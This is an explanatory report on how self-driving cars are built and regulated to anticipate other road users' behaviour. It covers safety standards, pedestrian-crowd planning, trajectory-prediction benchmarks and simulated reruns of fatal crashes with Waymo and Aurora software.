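Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. The 2020 paper called the choice a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Regulators have mostly declined to set numbers and written their standards in words instead.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by IEEE, a professional body for engineers, also sets no numerical values. According to IEEE's working group on behavioural safety, the standard gives, for a range of scenarios, the minimum set of assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. One such assumption might be that the car in front can brake no harder than some maximum rate. A companion guide, IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose the values, revise them as a scenario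 unfolds and check the results. The working group warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the standard, dated 2025.

Developers can use recorded traffic to set limits on the motions a car should expect from other road users. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the IEEE method by defining the scenarios, identifying the motions that matter for safety and setting limits on each from traffic data. Such limits miss rare behaviour. A limit that covers 99.9 per cent of recorded braking leaves out one case in a thousand, and a large fleet will meet such cases every day. Ordinary recordings also contain few drunk drivers, so the limits describe normal drivers best.

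European Union law comes closest to specifying whose mistakes a car must allow for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to handle all "reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain. These include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so a manufacturer cannot excuse a failure merely because the event was rare. The regulation's definition of operational safety expressly covers foreseeable errors by other road users. The car must also anticipate risks such as a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle or a vehicle cutting in.

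The 2022 text defines 35 terms but does not define "reasonably foreseeable". In its comments on the draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, welcomed the duty to anticipate but complained that the draft did not explicitly make this duty part of the assessment. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, and the rules remain in force.

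In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-rules forum adopted worldwide rules that require automated driving systems (ADS) to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Mobileye's researchers had much the same goal, but the UN text gives no formula for achieving it, and Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

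The forum wrote two versions because countries belong to two different vehicle treaties. One version, draft UN Regulation 185, was not yet law in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the treaty's members six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. Officials are still working out how to judge a car against the standard of a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance under which a manufacturer would explain its own method. The manufacturer could compare the car with a mathematical model of a good driver or test it for particular behaviours, and inspectors would not presume that either approach was better.

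Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026, the government published draft principles for public consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed to set the standard at that minimum and to define it through behaviours such as anticipating hazards and dealing safely with other road users. It decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets would be too small to prove they had met it.

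The draft specifies that any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This is a stricter test than comparison with the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. Some respondents to an earlier government call for evidence wanted a still higher standard, while another warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around cars that drove too cautiously. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation would close on 9 September and that the final principles would go to Parliament in 2027.

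The United States has no comparable federal rule, and Sidley considered it almost certain that it would not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the public can comment until July 2027.

These rules set how well the car must drive, and only indirectly what it must expect from others. A careful driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow it. But no legislature has said whether a careful driver should expect the car ahead to brake at 6 m/s² or 8 m/s². For now, each company chooses its own figure and defends it to inspectors where the law requires approval.

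### The freezing robot

RSS assumes limits on what other people might do, but a planner must also predict what they probably will do. Even a cautious planner can fail at this. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots moving through crowds and found that once the surroundings became complex enough, existing planners judged every way forward unsafe, and the robot stopped or made needless detours. This is called the "freezing robot" problem.

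A robot on a pavement 12 metres wide might face four people walking towards it, spaced 3 metres apart. The planner predicts each person's movement separately and marks off everywhere that person might plausibly be. Each marked area widens by half a metre on each side every second, so after three seconds it is 3 metres wide, and the four areas together cover the whole pavement. The planner then finds no free path, although the people would walk around the robot.

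Many researchers tried to prevent freezing by predicting people's movements more accurately, but Trautman and Krause argued that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty had much to do with the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) makes the stronger claim that even a robot that knew everyone's exact path would freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. If four friends are walking shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast that leaves out their reactions to the robot still shows no gap between them. People get through such groups because someone steps aside for them, which a planner can't account for if it treats other people's paths as fixed.

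Joint prediction removes the error by forecasting the robot and the people together. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian meet head-on in a corridor, and each is equally likely to pass along the north or south wall. Predicting their paths independently gives four combinations, each with a probability of 25 per cent, and two of them are collisions. Whichever side the robot picks, it faces a 50 per cent chance of a collision, so it stops. A joint prediction gives the collisions almost no probability, because both parties are trying to avoid them, which leaves about 50 per cent for each of the two safe combinations. The robot can then pick the north wall and expect the pedestrian to take the south.

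*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) gives a plausible mathematical form for this weighting. For each pair of robot and human paths, the planner takes the distance between robot and person at every moment in the forecast and calculates 1 − exp(−distance²/2γ), where γ sets how much room people like to give one another. The result is zero if the two are in the same place and close to one if they are well apart. The planner multiplies the results for all the moments together and scales the pair's probability by the product, so a pair of paths that collides at any moment gets a probability of zero.

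Experiments in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* supported the idea. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner of this kind did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman argued that the two weaker planners captured the main features of nearly every existing method. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) objected that hand-written functions of distance capture only simple interactions, and developed a method that models the joint distribution of everyone's paths in more complex crowds.

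The robots in this research moved among people on foot, where a misjudgement usually causes an awkward pause. Cars can freeze in the same way, with more serious consequences. The plainest example is Google's car at the four-way stop in 2009. Cars can also freeze when merging. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors described a car that changes lanes only when the gap is big enough that nobody else has to adjust. They called that policy over-cautious for most societies and predicted that such a car would block traffic.

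### Planning around other people's reactions

Google's engineers got their car through four-way stops by making it inch forward, which prompts other drivers to give way. A planner can generate such moves itself if it has a model of how people respond. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed one in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They assumed that a human driver chooses the action that scores highest on a reward function, which combines goals such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. They estimated the weight of each goal from recordings of people driving.

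For each candidate manoeuvre, the planner calculates the human's best response, then picks the manoeuvre that scores best for the car given that response. This produced tactics that nobody had programmed, such as merging in front of a driver to make them slow down and backing up slightly at a junction to encourage the other driver to go first.

Drivers differ in how much they care about others, so a single reward function fits some of them badly. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Wilko Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, expressed as an angle φ (phi). A driver weighs outcomes as cos φ × own benefit + sin φ × the other person's benefit. An angle of zero means pure selfishness, and 45 degrees means equal concern for both. Suppose that letting a car merge delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the merging car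 6. The driver gives way if 6 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which holds for angles above about 18 degrees. The software estimates the angle from how someone drives, then calculates a set of manoeuvres in which each driver is making the best reply to the other.

Other researchers had developed similar ideas using different methods. The 2019 survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* describes planners that randomly sample many combinations of road users' future movements, treat traffic as a turn-based game, or simulate how surrounding traffic would respond to each of several driving policies.

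The main risk in all of them is that the model of the other person may be wrong. A planner that counts on a reaction can steer the car into a space that the other driver never opens, while one that ignores reactions errs by waiting too long. Sadigh's model assumed that the simulated human would respond perfectly to the car's whole planned manoeuvre, but a real driver can see only what the car has done so far and may not be looking.

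An average yielding rate can hide the danger from distracted drivers. Suppose that 95 per cent of attentive drivers make room for a merging car, but only 10 per cent of drivers handling a phone do. If 4.5 per cent of drivers are handling a phone, as NHTSA's roadside observers found, then about 91 per cent of all drivers make room. In a thousand merges, 88 drivers would not. About 48 of them would be attentive drivers who chose not to yield but would probably brake if the car merged anyway. The other 40 would be looking at their phones, and a planner relying on the 91 per cent figure would have no warning of them. Watching the driver for a second or two helps, because a driver who has already slowed down has probably seen the car.

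The model can also go out of date. Engineers fit it to recordings of people responding to human drivers, but people may treat a driverless car differently, especially once they learn that it always yields. The Mobileye researchers similarly argued in 2017 that a simulator might reproduce crash rates accurately for one version of the software, yet fail to show that an odd manoeuvre in the next version confuses human drivers.

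Designers can limit the harm by making the car test its prediction before relying on it. The car signals, moves to the edge of its lane and watches the driver behind in the next lane. If that driver slows, the car completes the merge. Otherwise, it still has room to drop back. An RSS-style check can enforce this by blocking the final move until the gap is safe. The car will then pass up some gaps that a human driver would take after a nod from the other driver.

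## Tests of trajectory prediction on recorded traffic

Researchers can test many thousands of predictions without putting a driverless car on the road. They give the software the first few seconds of each recording of real traffic and measure how far its forecasts are from what people did next. Scores have improved a great deal since 2021, which would not have happened if human road users were simply too erratic to forecast. However, the recordings contain few drunk drivers or red-light runners.

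### From tracks to possible futures

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo, describes a good example of a modern predictor. The predictor's inputs include each nearby road user's position, heading, speed and size over the past five seconds, a map that represents the road as short labelled lines, and the recent state of the traffic lights. These inputs don't show which way a driver is looking.

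A neural network called the encoder converts the inputs into numbers that represent the whole scene. Another network, the decoder, builds one possible future step by step, as a language model writes a sentence word by word. At each step it calculates probabilities for a fixed set of small movements and draws one at random for each of eight road users. The next step depends on all the movements so far, so if a van slows down in this version of the future, a cyclist may go first.

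Each run produces one possible 11-second future. The software does 64 runs and groups similar paths, which leaves 12 candidates for each road user. A candidate's probability is roughly its share of the runs, so if the van carries straight on in 48 of the 64, that path gets about 75 per cent. The candidates and their probabilities then go to the planner. In Waymo's simulator tests, a version of the same network also did the planning. It generated 128 possible paths for the car, picked the most typical one with some allowance for making progress, drove the first tenth of a second of that path and then repeated the process.

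Many other predictors generate all their candidates at once, and these can turn out too alike. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, trace the problem to training data in which each recording shows only one future, although the driver could have done several things. Training usually corrects the candidate closest to the recorded path and gives the others little guidance, so they often end up nearly identical. Zhou's team made each candidate depend on the ones before it, which pushes later candidates towards futures the earlier ones have not covered.

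### How researchers score a forecast

The basic measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between a road user's predicted and actual positions. Average displacement error is the mean over the whole forecast, and final displacement error is the distance at its last moment. Because a predictor offers several paths, typically six, benchmarks usually score only the path closest to the one the road user took.

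The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate forecast ends close enough to the road user's actual position. On Argoverse 2, a public dataset, the limit is 2 metres. Waymo's limits are looser for longer forecasts and faster road users. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) sets them, for a forecast eight seconds ahead, at 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthways for a fast vehicle, and at half that for anyone moving at walking pace.

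None of these measures tests the probabilities assigned to the paths, and a predictor can lower its displacement error by offering more paths. Ettinger's team therefore added mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards predictors that give high probabilities to correct paths and low ones to wrong paths. It averages over eight path shapes, such as straight, left turn and U-turn, so that rare shapes count as much as common ones. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page describes a variant, soft mean average precision, that does not penalise a predictor for offering several correct paths. Argoverse 2 instead adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability of the best path, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). If the best path ends 1 metre off and has a probability of 20 per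 cent, the score is 1.64.

All of these are averages, which can hide a large error on the rare driver who matters most. Suppose 1,000 vans approach a red light at 15 metres a second, each 40 metres from the line. 999 of them stop, and one carries on at the same speed. Predictor A outputs six slightly different stopping paths. After eight seconds, the closest path is half a metre off for each van that stops and 80 metres off for the one that doesn't, which gives a mean final error of 0.58 metres. Predictor B uses one of its six paths to cover running the light. Its closest path is 0.6 metres off for each van that stops and 1 metre off for the one that doesn't. Its mean is 0.60 metres, so it ranks below A.

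B has a lower miss rate, but only by 0.1 percentage points, which a results table rounded to two decimal places would not show. Sorting by path shape makes little difference because every van in the example travels straight.

In live driving, A's mistake would not last eight seconds, because the software keeps making new forecasts. After one second the van is 25 metres from the line and could still stop by braking at 4.5 m/s². After two seconds it is 10 metres away and would need to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than its tyres can deliver. Any reasonable predictor would by then predict that the van will run the light, but the van reaches the line only two-thirds of a second later. A planner that had allowed a small probability for this from the start could have held back sooner. Benchmarks that score one forecast per scene do not measure the correction or the consequences of making it late.

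### The main public datasets

Waymo released its Open Motion Dataset in 2021. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Argo AI, a self-driving company, built the dataset of the same name. Each dataset covers six American cities. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of rare events that Waymo added for testing complete driving systems.

| Dataset | Size | What the software must forecast | How the researchers chose scenes |
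|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | About 104,000 clips of 20 seconds (574 hours) | Other road users for 8 seconds, after seeing 1 second | Database searches for merges, lane changes, turns, close encounters and hard acceleration |
| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 clips of 11 seconds (763 hours) | Other road users for 6 seconds, after seeing 5 seconds | An "interestingness" score based on factors such as unusual motion and complex roads |
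| WOD-E2E | 4,021 clips of 20 seconds | The car's own path for 5 seconds | Software searches, then human review, for events in under 0.03% of driving |

Both motion datasets leave out most uneventful driving and favour complicated manoeuvres, most of which are legal. Their published selection criteria don't include whether a driver was drunk, distracted or breaking the law.

The WOD-E2E dataset comes closer to the behaviour that worries engineers. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of Waymo's logs, software picked out about 0.1 per cent of the driving, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of that. Its scenario categories include road users who break the rules at traffic lights, cyclists who lose control, and pedestrians whose unsafe manoeuvres are "specific to the autonomous vehicle", which may cover people who step out to tease the vehicle. They also include roadworks, animals and fallen furniture,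 so a good score does not necessarily show that a system can cope with erratic people.

The scoring is different too. Human raters give three possible paths for the car up to 10 points each, taking off two for anything unsafe, illegal or late and one for needless braking or dawdling. The software gets the score of the best-rated path it stays close to, with a minimum of 4. The submissions that the Waymo team describes in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. In rare situations, matching the recorded path is a poor guide to driving well. One entry, WayNet, came among the closest to the path the car actually took, but the raters' scores put it below most of the others.

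### How far the scores have moved

The simplest predictor assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. Ettinger and colleagues found that over eight seconds its average error for vehicles was 11 metres and its miss rate was 95 per cent. A simple neural network that used only each vehicle's own motion cut the average error to 2.63 metres. Adding the map, the traffic lights and the surrounding traffic reduced the error to 1.34 metres and the miss rate to 25 per cent. About half of the simple network's error therefore came from missing context. For example, it is easier to predict that a car will slow down when the software has data on the red light ahead.

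Later gains have been smaller for single road users and larger for pairs who affect each other. The table lists the lowest figures from several published comparisons. Unless otherwise noted, these are final errors in metres for the best of six predicted paths.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, miss rate | 17% (December 2022) | 13% (October 2026) |
| Argoverse 2, final error | 1.34 | 1.16 |
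| Argoverse 2, final error of the top-ranked path | 4.48 | 3.74 |
| Waymo, single road users, miss rate | 13.1% (a 2022 model, MTR) | 10.8% (April 2025) |
| Waymo, interacting road users, miss rate | 77.5% (Waymo's baseline) | 37.8% (2025 challenge winner) |
| Waymo, interacting road users, final error | 5.03 | 1.69 |

Wilson's team reported the earlier Argoverse figures, and Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026) reported the later ones in *MoCAR*. *IMPACT* (2025) lists the Waymo results for single road users, and Zhou's team, whose model won the 2025 challenge, gives the results for interacting road users. The interaction test is harder because the forecasts for all the road users must be right in the same predicted future, as *MotionLM* (2023) explains for pairs.

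Progress has been slow lately. MoCAR's 13 per cent miss rate on Argoverse 2 only matches that of DeMo, a 2024 model. On the version that scores several road users together, *IMR* (2026) improved the previous best by 0.06 on the measure that combines final error and probability. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, although the leaderboards remain open. Researchers may be approaching the limit of what can be predicted from these recordings, or may have moved on to other tests. A top-ranked path that is nearly 4 metres off after six seconds can put a car in the wrong lane, so planners still need the other predicted paths.

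### Hard scenes and impaired drivers

Xu, Cheng and Sester also tested three models separately on road users who turned by at least 45 degrees during the forecast. There were 3,007 such cases, about 12 per cent of the validation set.

| Model | Miss rate, sharper turns | Miss rate, all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet (2023) | 36% | 13% |
| DONUT (2025) | 31% | 12% |
| MoCAR (2026) | 28% | 12% |

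MoCAR's final error also nearly doubled on the turns, from 1.07 to 1.99 metres. The newer models improved mainly on the hard cases, which is encouraging because an overall average understates that progress. But left turns are ordinary driving rather than misconduct, and a model can learn a great deal about them from the map, which doesn't help it predict what a driver who has fallen asleep will do.

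Interactions are even harder to predict. Waymo's 2021 baseline missed 24 per cent of vehicles in ordinary scenes. If its errors on two vehicles were independent, it would miss at least one of them 42 per cent of the time. In scenes that Waymo chose for their interactions, it missed at least one of the pair 67 per cent of the time. Part of the difference comes from the crude way the baseline combined separate forecasts, and much of the later improvement came from models that forecast the pair together.

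Two models with equal scores on one dataset can also perform very differently on another. Xu, Cheng and Sester took models trained on Argoverse 2 and tested them on the older Argoverse dataset without retraining. DeMo missed 25 per cent of cases and MoCAR 11 per cent, although the two tie on Argoverse 2.

These benchmarks do not identify drunk drivers, so they cannot show how well software predicts them. In principle, a car's motion can reveal that its driver is drunk. Suppose such a driver drifts across the lane and back over six seconds. The one second of history in Waymo's motion benchmark would show a slight sideways movement, much like the start of an ordinary lane change, while the five seconds in Argoverse 2 would show most of the weave. A robotaxi can follow a car for longer than five seconds, so the benchmarks may understate how well it could recognise such driving.

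Distracted drivers often give no such warning. A view of the driver's face or hands might help, but Waymo's motion dataset lacks full camera images, as Xu and colleagues at Waymo point out, so researchers cannot use it to test this properly.

If the software cannot tell which driver is distracted, it should give every driver some small probability of failing to brake. That probability has to be about right in absolute terms, so Zhou and colleagues seem too generous in considering the relative ranking of candidate paths sufficient for planning. A predictor could rank "runs the red light" last of six paths whether its true probability is 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent. Over 100,000 turns across a junction, a fleet would meet 2,000 such drivers at the higher probability and 20 at the lower, and a sensible planner would wait much more often at the higher. Xu, Cheng and Sester, who tested their own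 model's probabilities only for ranking, are more careful and say that nobody has yet tested whether those probabilities suit a planner.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Baniodeh and colleagues wanted to know how far prediction improves with scale alone. They trained 84 versions of their model, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They measured loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what people really did. For the best model at each level of computing power C, the loss closely followed the formula:

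loss = a·C^b + L∞

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing power grows, and the loss approaches its lower limit, L∞. Each tenfold increase in computing power was best used to train a model about 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples.

If the floor came entirely from people's free choices, no amount of data or computing could remove it. The Waymo team did not settle what caused it, but mainly suspected a limited dataset, overlapping training examples, and inputs that left out much of what the sensors had recorded. The study therefore does not measure how unpredictable people are.

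It also does not show whether predictions of rare behaviour improve as fast as predictions of ordinary driving. The team split its results by type of road user, such as pedestrians and cyclists, but not by how they behaved, and acknowledged that most of the data is uneventful driving. If 0.03 per cent of its 5.6 million miles involved rare events, as in Waymo's other logs, that would be about 1,700 miles. Doubling the dataset would add another 5.6 million miles, but only about 1,700 of them would involve rare events. Deliberately including more rare scenes should work better, and Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found significant gains from doing so.

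### Simulated road users that react

A recording cannot show how people would have responded if the car had driven differently. In an open-loop test, researchers only compare the software's output with the recording. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, and each decision affects what happens next.

Some closed-loop tests, including the one in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), still replay the recorded movements of all other road users. Suppose a recorded van is travelling at 15 metres a second, 20 metres behind the car. If the planner under test has slowed the car to 10 metres a second because of a pedestrian near the kerb, the replayed van hits the car four seconds later. A real driver would probably have braked. Replay can therefore penalise a cautious planner, and it can't show whether people would take advantage of that caution. It also can't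 reveal whether a planner freezes because it ignores other people's willingness to make room.

Baniodeh and colleagues used both replayed road users and simulated ones trained to imitate real people. The number of failed scenarios fell as the models grew and their prediction scores improved. Earlier researchers often found that good open-loop scores did not carry over to closed-loop driving, but they compared models of different designs. The Waymo result suggests that better prediction helps when the design stays the same. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a scenario counted as a failure if the car either caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

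The tests depend on how realistically their simulated people behave, which Waymo measures in a separate benchmark, the *Sim Agents* challenge. Each simulator receives one second of traffic and must generate 32 different continuations in which the road users react to one another. Waymo then scores how well the road users' movements, interactions and use of the road match real behaviour. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, an outside copy of the leaderboard, lists the best realism score as 78.58 out of 100, for a September 2025 model called SMART-R1. The best entry from January 2026 scored 78.51.

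A high realism score mostly reflects ordinary traffic. If one scene in a thousand contained a drunk driver and the simulator failed completely on it, the leading score would drop by only about 0.08 points. Engineers who want to test a car against drunk drivers therefore have to add them deliberately. Waymo also held a contest in 2025 for software that generates whole traffic scenarios.

Generative world models extend the same idea. These neural networks generate the future of a whole scene, sometimes as video, and can take the car's own actions into account. Baniodeh and colleagues describe their joint forecasts of eight road users as a simple form of world modelling. They also cite a 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues, who trained a video world model on 4,700 hours of driving and found that larger versions produced better videos. With such a model, an engineer could start from an ordinary junction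 and generate hundreds of versions in which somebody runs a red light, at different speeds and from different directions.

Generating examples with a model would solve the shortage, but the simulated people might not behave as real ones do. A model trained on few drunk drivers may generate one who weaves too regularly or brakes too promptly, and a planner could learn to handle that driver but fail with a real one. To check the generated behaviour, engineers need detailed records of what impaired and distracted drivers did, including in the seconds before real crashes.

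## Simulations that put a driverless car into human-caused crashes

Researchers can use police files on fatal crashes to rebuild a crash in a simulator, replace one of the drivers with driving software, and rerun the scene to see whether the crash still happens. This method, which engineers call counterfactual simulation, tests the software against errors that people actually made, such as running a red light.

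In such a study, the initiator is the party whose unexpected move created the conflict, and the responder is the party who had to react. Neither label assigns legal fault. A driver who turns left across oncoming traffic is normally the initiator, even if the oncoming car was speeding. Software in the initiator's place only has to avoid making the original mistake, while software in the responder's place has to cope with someone else's. Results for the responder are therefore better evidence of whether unpredictable road users are a barrier to driverless cars.

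### The fatal crashes of Chandler, Arizona

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes that occurred between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a city near Phoenix where Waymo carries passengers. Public agencies supplied usable records for 92 of the crashes, and the team excluded one of those because the road had since changed. They also excluded roles that Waymo's minivan could not take, such as a motorcyclist or lorry driver, and roads that were off Waymo's map or had speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39 responders for the simulated minivan to replace.

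An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where they existed, the cars' data recorders. The firm did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why.

Replacing the human driver with Waymo's software changes the timing of a crash. If the original driver was doing 20 mph over the limit when somebody ran a red light, the software, which keeps to the limit, would start from the same spot and reach the junction after the other vehicle had gone. The researchers therefore adjusted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. The software began far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, and then drove as it normally would. The other party followed a fixed path and never braked or swerved. The team ran each scene five times and counted the worst result.

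When the software replaced the initiator, it avoided all 52 crashes without hard braking or sharp steering. It stopped at red lights, stayed in its lane and waited for adequate gaps. Most of these crashes began with conduct that the software's programming rules out, which makes the result less impressive. Scanlon and his co-authors acknowledged that replaying human mistakes also can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

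The responder results were more mixed:

| Conflict | Replays | Avoided | Softened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning vehicle at a junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Struck from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided 82 per cent of the 39 crashes that other people started. With so few cases the figure is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 91 per cent.

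The avoided crashes involved much of the human behaviour that engineers complain about. The other driver ran a red light in eleven of the junction replays, and the software avoided a crash in all eleven. Nine of the ten pedestrians were crossing away from a crosswalk or against the lights, and the tenth was jogging in a traffic lane on a 45 mph road. Waymo (2021) pointed out that the surrounding county regularly has one of the highest pedestrian death rates in the country. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software had slowed or moved early enough to need no emergency manoeuvre.

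In all four crashes that the driverless car made less severe but did not prevent, somebody turned left across its path at the last moment. In the best case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, and the estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 11 per cent to under 1 per cent. In the worst case, a motorcyclist turned in front of the car, the impact speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the estimated risk was still 37 per cent.

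The three unchanged crashes were all rear-end collisions. One of the struck cars was waiting at a red light, one was just pulling away on green and one was driving at a steady speed. The software did much the same as the original drivers, and had little opportunity to do anything else. A car's own driving may still affect its risk of being rear-ended, since *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often than cars with human drivers.

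Other people's conduct seems to make some crashes unavoidable for a driverless car, but in Chandler there were few of these. In each, another driver either turned too late for anyone to stop or hit the car from behind.

### An attentive driver for comparison

The 82 per cent figure overstates the software's advantage over human drivers, because the set includes only crashes in which the human responder failed to prevent a death. It excludes drivers who saw a red-light runner and braked in time, so human drivers score zero by construction. Police also reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, and a driverless car should do better than an impaired driver.

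Waymo's researchers built a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a mathematical model of a good human driver. Waymo released its comparison of the automated system with NIEON, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, in 2022, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) published it through SAE International with the same figures.

NIEON has no fixed reaction time. Its response depends on surprise, following a framework developed by Johan Engström, one of the Waymo researchers. A driver approaching a junction expects a car waiting at the side road to stay there. When it creeps forward, the driver has a first hint that the expectation is wrong, and the evidence builds until a collision course is obvious. The interval between the first hint and that point is the ramp-up time. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line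 to 36 crashes and near-crashes from the SHRP 2 recordings, all with unimpaired drivers who were watching the road:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The model responds after about 0.9 seconds if the car ahead brakes so hard that the danger is clear within half a second, and after about 1.6 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become clear. A single average reaction time would be too slow for the first case and too fast for the second. The researchers fitted similar models to other kinds of conflict.

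Once NIEON responds, its braking builds to 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds, and it can swerve to either side while braking. It takes over only after a conflict has begun, at the speed and position that Waymo's software had set. The comparison therefore covers emergency reactions but not defensive driving.

Scanlon's team set aside the three rear-end collisions, leaving 36 crashes. Waymo's ordinary cautious driving had prevented 20 of these before any emergency arose. The two drivers then faced the other 16:

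| Outcome in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Softened | 4 | 5 |
| Not softened | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

All six of NIEON's crashes involved left turns, and in three of them it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded sooner. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence by itself, because if the two drivers were equally good, both cases would still favour Waymo a quarter of the time. The software's lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid is stronger evidence.

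NIEON's score may matter more to the wider argument. An attentive human who approached these situations as cautiously as Waymo's software would have avoided 30 of the 36 crashes. Someone else's bad driving started all of them, but most happened only because a second driver was going too fast, not looking or slow to act, so software does not need superhuman reflexes to prevent those.

Scanlon and colleagues stressed that no real person performs like NIEON every time. Waymo (2022) said the aim was to demonstrate a method, not to set the standard a driverless car should meet, and added that nobody could avoid every crash on today's roads.

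Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo extended this approach in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026). They simulated a driver who imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle and at first gives most weight to those that obey the rules. If the other vehicle breaks a rule, for instance by drifting over the centre line, the driver stops assuming that it will follow them. Once the accumulated evidence that the current plan is failing crosses a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan that avoids a crash without needlessly harsh braking or steering.

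The researchers tuned the model by hand to match how people respond to a braking car ahead and to an oncoming car that cuts across their path. With the same settings, the model also reproduced human responses in a Canadian driving-simulator experiment in which a car failed to give way at a junction. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because they had not adjusted the model for that situation. Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it as the "careful, competent" human driver, a phrase close to the wording of British law, when judging its cars.

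### Trucks, freeways and wrong-way drivers

The Chandler study stopped at 45 mph, so it contains no freeway crashes. Aurora has published results for its self-driving trucks on faster roads, though in much less detail. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) says the company studied 32 fatal crashes involving tractor-trailers between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) reported that Aurora's system would have prevented all 29 crashes in which it could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the crash.

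This matches Waymo's perfect score as initiator. Both results show that the vehicle would not repeat the errors of the human it replaced, but not how it would respond to someone else's. Beuse gave no result for the other three crashes.

Aurora did try both roles in a second exercise, on 14 fatal crashes from Interstate 5 in Sacramento County. In *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), Aurora concluded that its system "would not have caused any of the fatal collisions". This is a weaker claim than saying it would have avoided them all, because a truck can be in a fatal crash it did not cause. Aurora did not say how many of the crashes would still have happened with its truck as the responder.

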